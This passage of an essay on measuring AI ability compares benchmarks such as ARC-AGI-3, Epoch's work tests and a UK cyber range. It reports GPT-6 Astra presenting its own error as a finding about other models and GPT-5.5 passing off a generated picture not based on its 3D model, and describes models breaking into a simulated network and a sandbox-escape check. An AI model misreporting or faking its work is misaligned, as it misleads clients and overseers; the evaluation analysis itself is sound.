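Epoch AI built a test from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade each result by hand against the requirements they would set for a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for staff on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra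 65%.

These two models allow a fairer comparison because they came out in the same month. Fable 5.2 is also ahead on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. But the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, and Astra leads on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The tasks come from fields where Kan and colleagues expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law, and leave out government and real estate. Which model is better at "real work" therefore depends on which work is chosen, just as scores in Chollet's formula depend on the weights given to tasks.

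The percentages are not comparable, because a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means roughly matching the median member of the public who finished each level, while success on the Remote Labor Index means matching a paid professional. Most of the people who tested the ARC-AGI-3 games in San Francisco would probably fail nearly all the freelance projects, because they have never used 3D modelling software or edited a video. That wouldn't show that they can't learn, and a system with a low score on the index could likewise be very good at learning new skills.

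### Why good players fall short at work

Part of the gap comes from how the work tests count success. Epoch accepts a result only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. With an 82% chance on each, the model would complete the whole task 14% of the time, and with 65%, about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each to succeed on half its attempts. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can meet most requirements on average and still complete almost no tasks.

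Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the tasks that remained.

Lack of knowledge explains less of why models fail. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works and annotated the poems with Auden's published comments. Mollick and other AI models checked the site and found no major errors. Some freelance projects require skills the models lack, such as transcribing music. But the Center for AI Safety found that models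 were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, so the amount of work isn't the main obstacle either.

Some failures look like failures to learn. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new graphic in that style. The model produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one. ARC puzzles also require learning from examples, usually only about three. The difference may be that a solver can check a puzzle rule exactly against every example, whereas nobody can write an exact test for whether a chart is too cluttered.

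On the other hand, Mollick gives a good example of learning outside the tests. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he knew, there were no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This resembles the case of the woman with the espresso machine, and suggests that the ability to understand an unfamiliar device extends beyond ARC-AGI-3.

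The clearest weakness is judging whether work is good. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra limited other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of noticing its own mistake. Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Fable 5.2's first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model didn't notice any of these problems itself, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

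The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness in freelance work and partly corrected it by adding a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. This improved the results, so the first agent could evidently do better than its first draft. But AI critics are also too lenient. The Center's AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

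ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require much of this kind of judgement because players soon see whether they have understood a game, whereas a designer may hear nothing until the client rejects the work. High scores in the games are therefore good evidence that a system can learn when its mistakes soon become obvious, but much weaker evidence that it can learn when it has to find them itself.

People learn judgement too. A junior designer draws many cluttered charts before simple ones come naturally. Epoch could test whether a model learns this way by giving it staff comments on twenty rejected charts and checking whether its next chart was acceptable. If the model improved as fast as a new employee, its present weakness would be a missing skill, but if the comments made no difference, the weakness would be in its ability to learn.

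### The moving target

ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, meaning what people can still learn more easily than machines. Once AI systems solve one test, the foundation builds another around something they still do badly. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap "definitionally a moving target".

Critics can object that no system will ever satisfy a definition tested in this way. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that AGI still required new ideas. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* gave models' limited ability to handle new fields as a key reason they fell short. By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra had cleared the bar of learning how unfamiliar worlds work and reaching goals in them without specific instructions. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the model's launch that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. ARC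 Prize called Astra a step change and real progress towards generalization, but did not call it AGI. Chollet reviewed that statement before publication.

The foundation can reply that it changed its tests but kept its definition of AGI. Its April paper and its September report define AGI in nearly the same words. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it also warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That warning is sound. If AGI means being able to acquire *any* skill a person can, no finite number of successes can establish it, because one skill that a system can't acquire is enough to rule it out.

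A fixed definition still needs a point at which the search for counterexamples ends. Writing about o3 in December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This answers the objection, because the foundation could try to build a new test and fail. But the verdict then depends partly on how hard people look for such tasks and which ones they consider.

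A low score can make the gap between AI and people look larger than it is if the test setup prevents a model from using abilities it has. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous, given how good the newest models were at mathematics and programming, but much of that failure came from the harness.

The foundation's reply may be harder to defend for its next test. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe the subject as open-ended innovation, and have sketched how their puzzle-solver might be extended to it. Earlier tests included only tasks that untrained people could do. Most people never produce an important new idea, so a test that required one would set a standard well above the human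 level in ARC Prize's definition. If ARC-AGI-4 instead requires small inventions that ordinary people manage, such as a new game to play with the objects on a table, the definition will stay the same.

The claim that AI can't invent is also harder to defend than it was a year ago. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to Faisal, the foundation's explanation is that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. On this view, the remaining challenge is to find the problem or a new way of seeing it. This is close to Weinbaum and Veitas's complaint that standard definitions of intelligence take goals for granted.

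Some evidence suggests such a gap. On Epoch's research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. But many professional researchers also spend most of their time extending other people's ideas. Comparing models with ordinary people would require testing those people on the same tasks, as ARC Prize did for its earlier tests.

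### Skill, reliability and behaviour

Evaluators deciding whether a system is safe to release or useful to buy need information that a measure of learning efficiency leaves out, most obviously how much skill the system has, regardless of where that skill came from.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attackers because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

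A company with a similar network would suffer the same damage whether Astra learned to break in from millions of training examples or worked out how during the attack, though Chollet's formula would score the model far lower in the first case. The institute judged that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking ability, a judgement based on what the models can do.

Evaluators also need to know how reliable a system is, and how reliable it must be depends on its use. If a model broke into such a network in one attempt out of ten, at $168 per attempt, an attacker who could keep trying would expect to spend about $1,680 to get in, which is still cheap. But a hospital would need someone to check every answer even from a system that chose the right drug nine times in ten. Hong and colleagues similarly say that office work meeting 65% of the requirements can be helpful,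 but a person still has to find and correct the mistakes.

Finally, a system's abilities don't determine what it will do with them. For a freelance project that required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. This is better evidence about whether to trust GPT-5.5 than about how quickly it learns. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a closed-off computer on which to run code and found no evidence that it had tried to break out. An attempt that left the game unchanged would not have affected its score. The UK institute's test, run with safeguards off, likewise measured what the models could do, not how they would respond to a stranger's request to attack a company.

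Learning efficiency still matters for safety, because a list of a system's present skills can go out of date as soon as people start using it. The models in the UK test did original security research to get into the network, so an examiner who had checked only whether they knew existing attacks would have underestimated them. Fable 5.2 had no instructions for Mollick's keyboard, but it could program it after reading some code. Better software can also bring out abilities that a release test missed, as a new harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. An evaluator who finds that a model lacks a dangerous skill should also give it a manual, tools and time to practise, and measure how quickly it acquires the skill.
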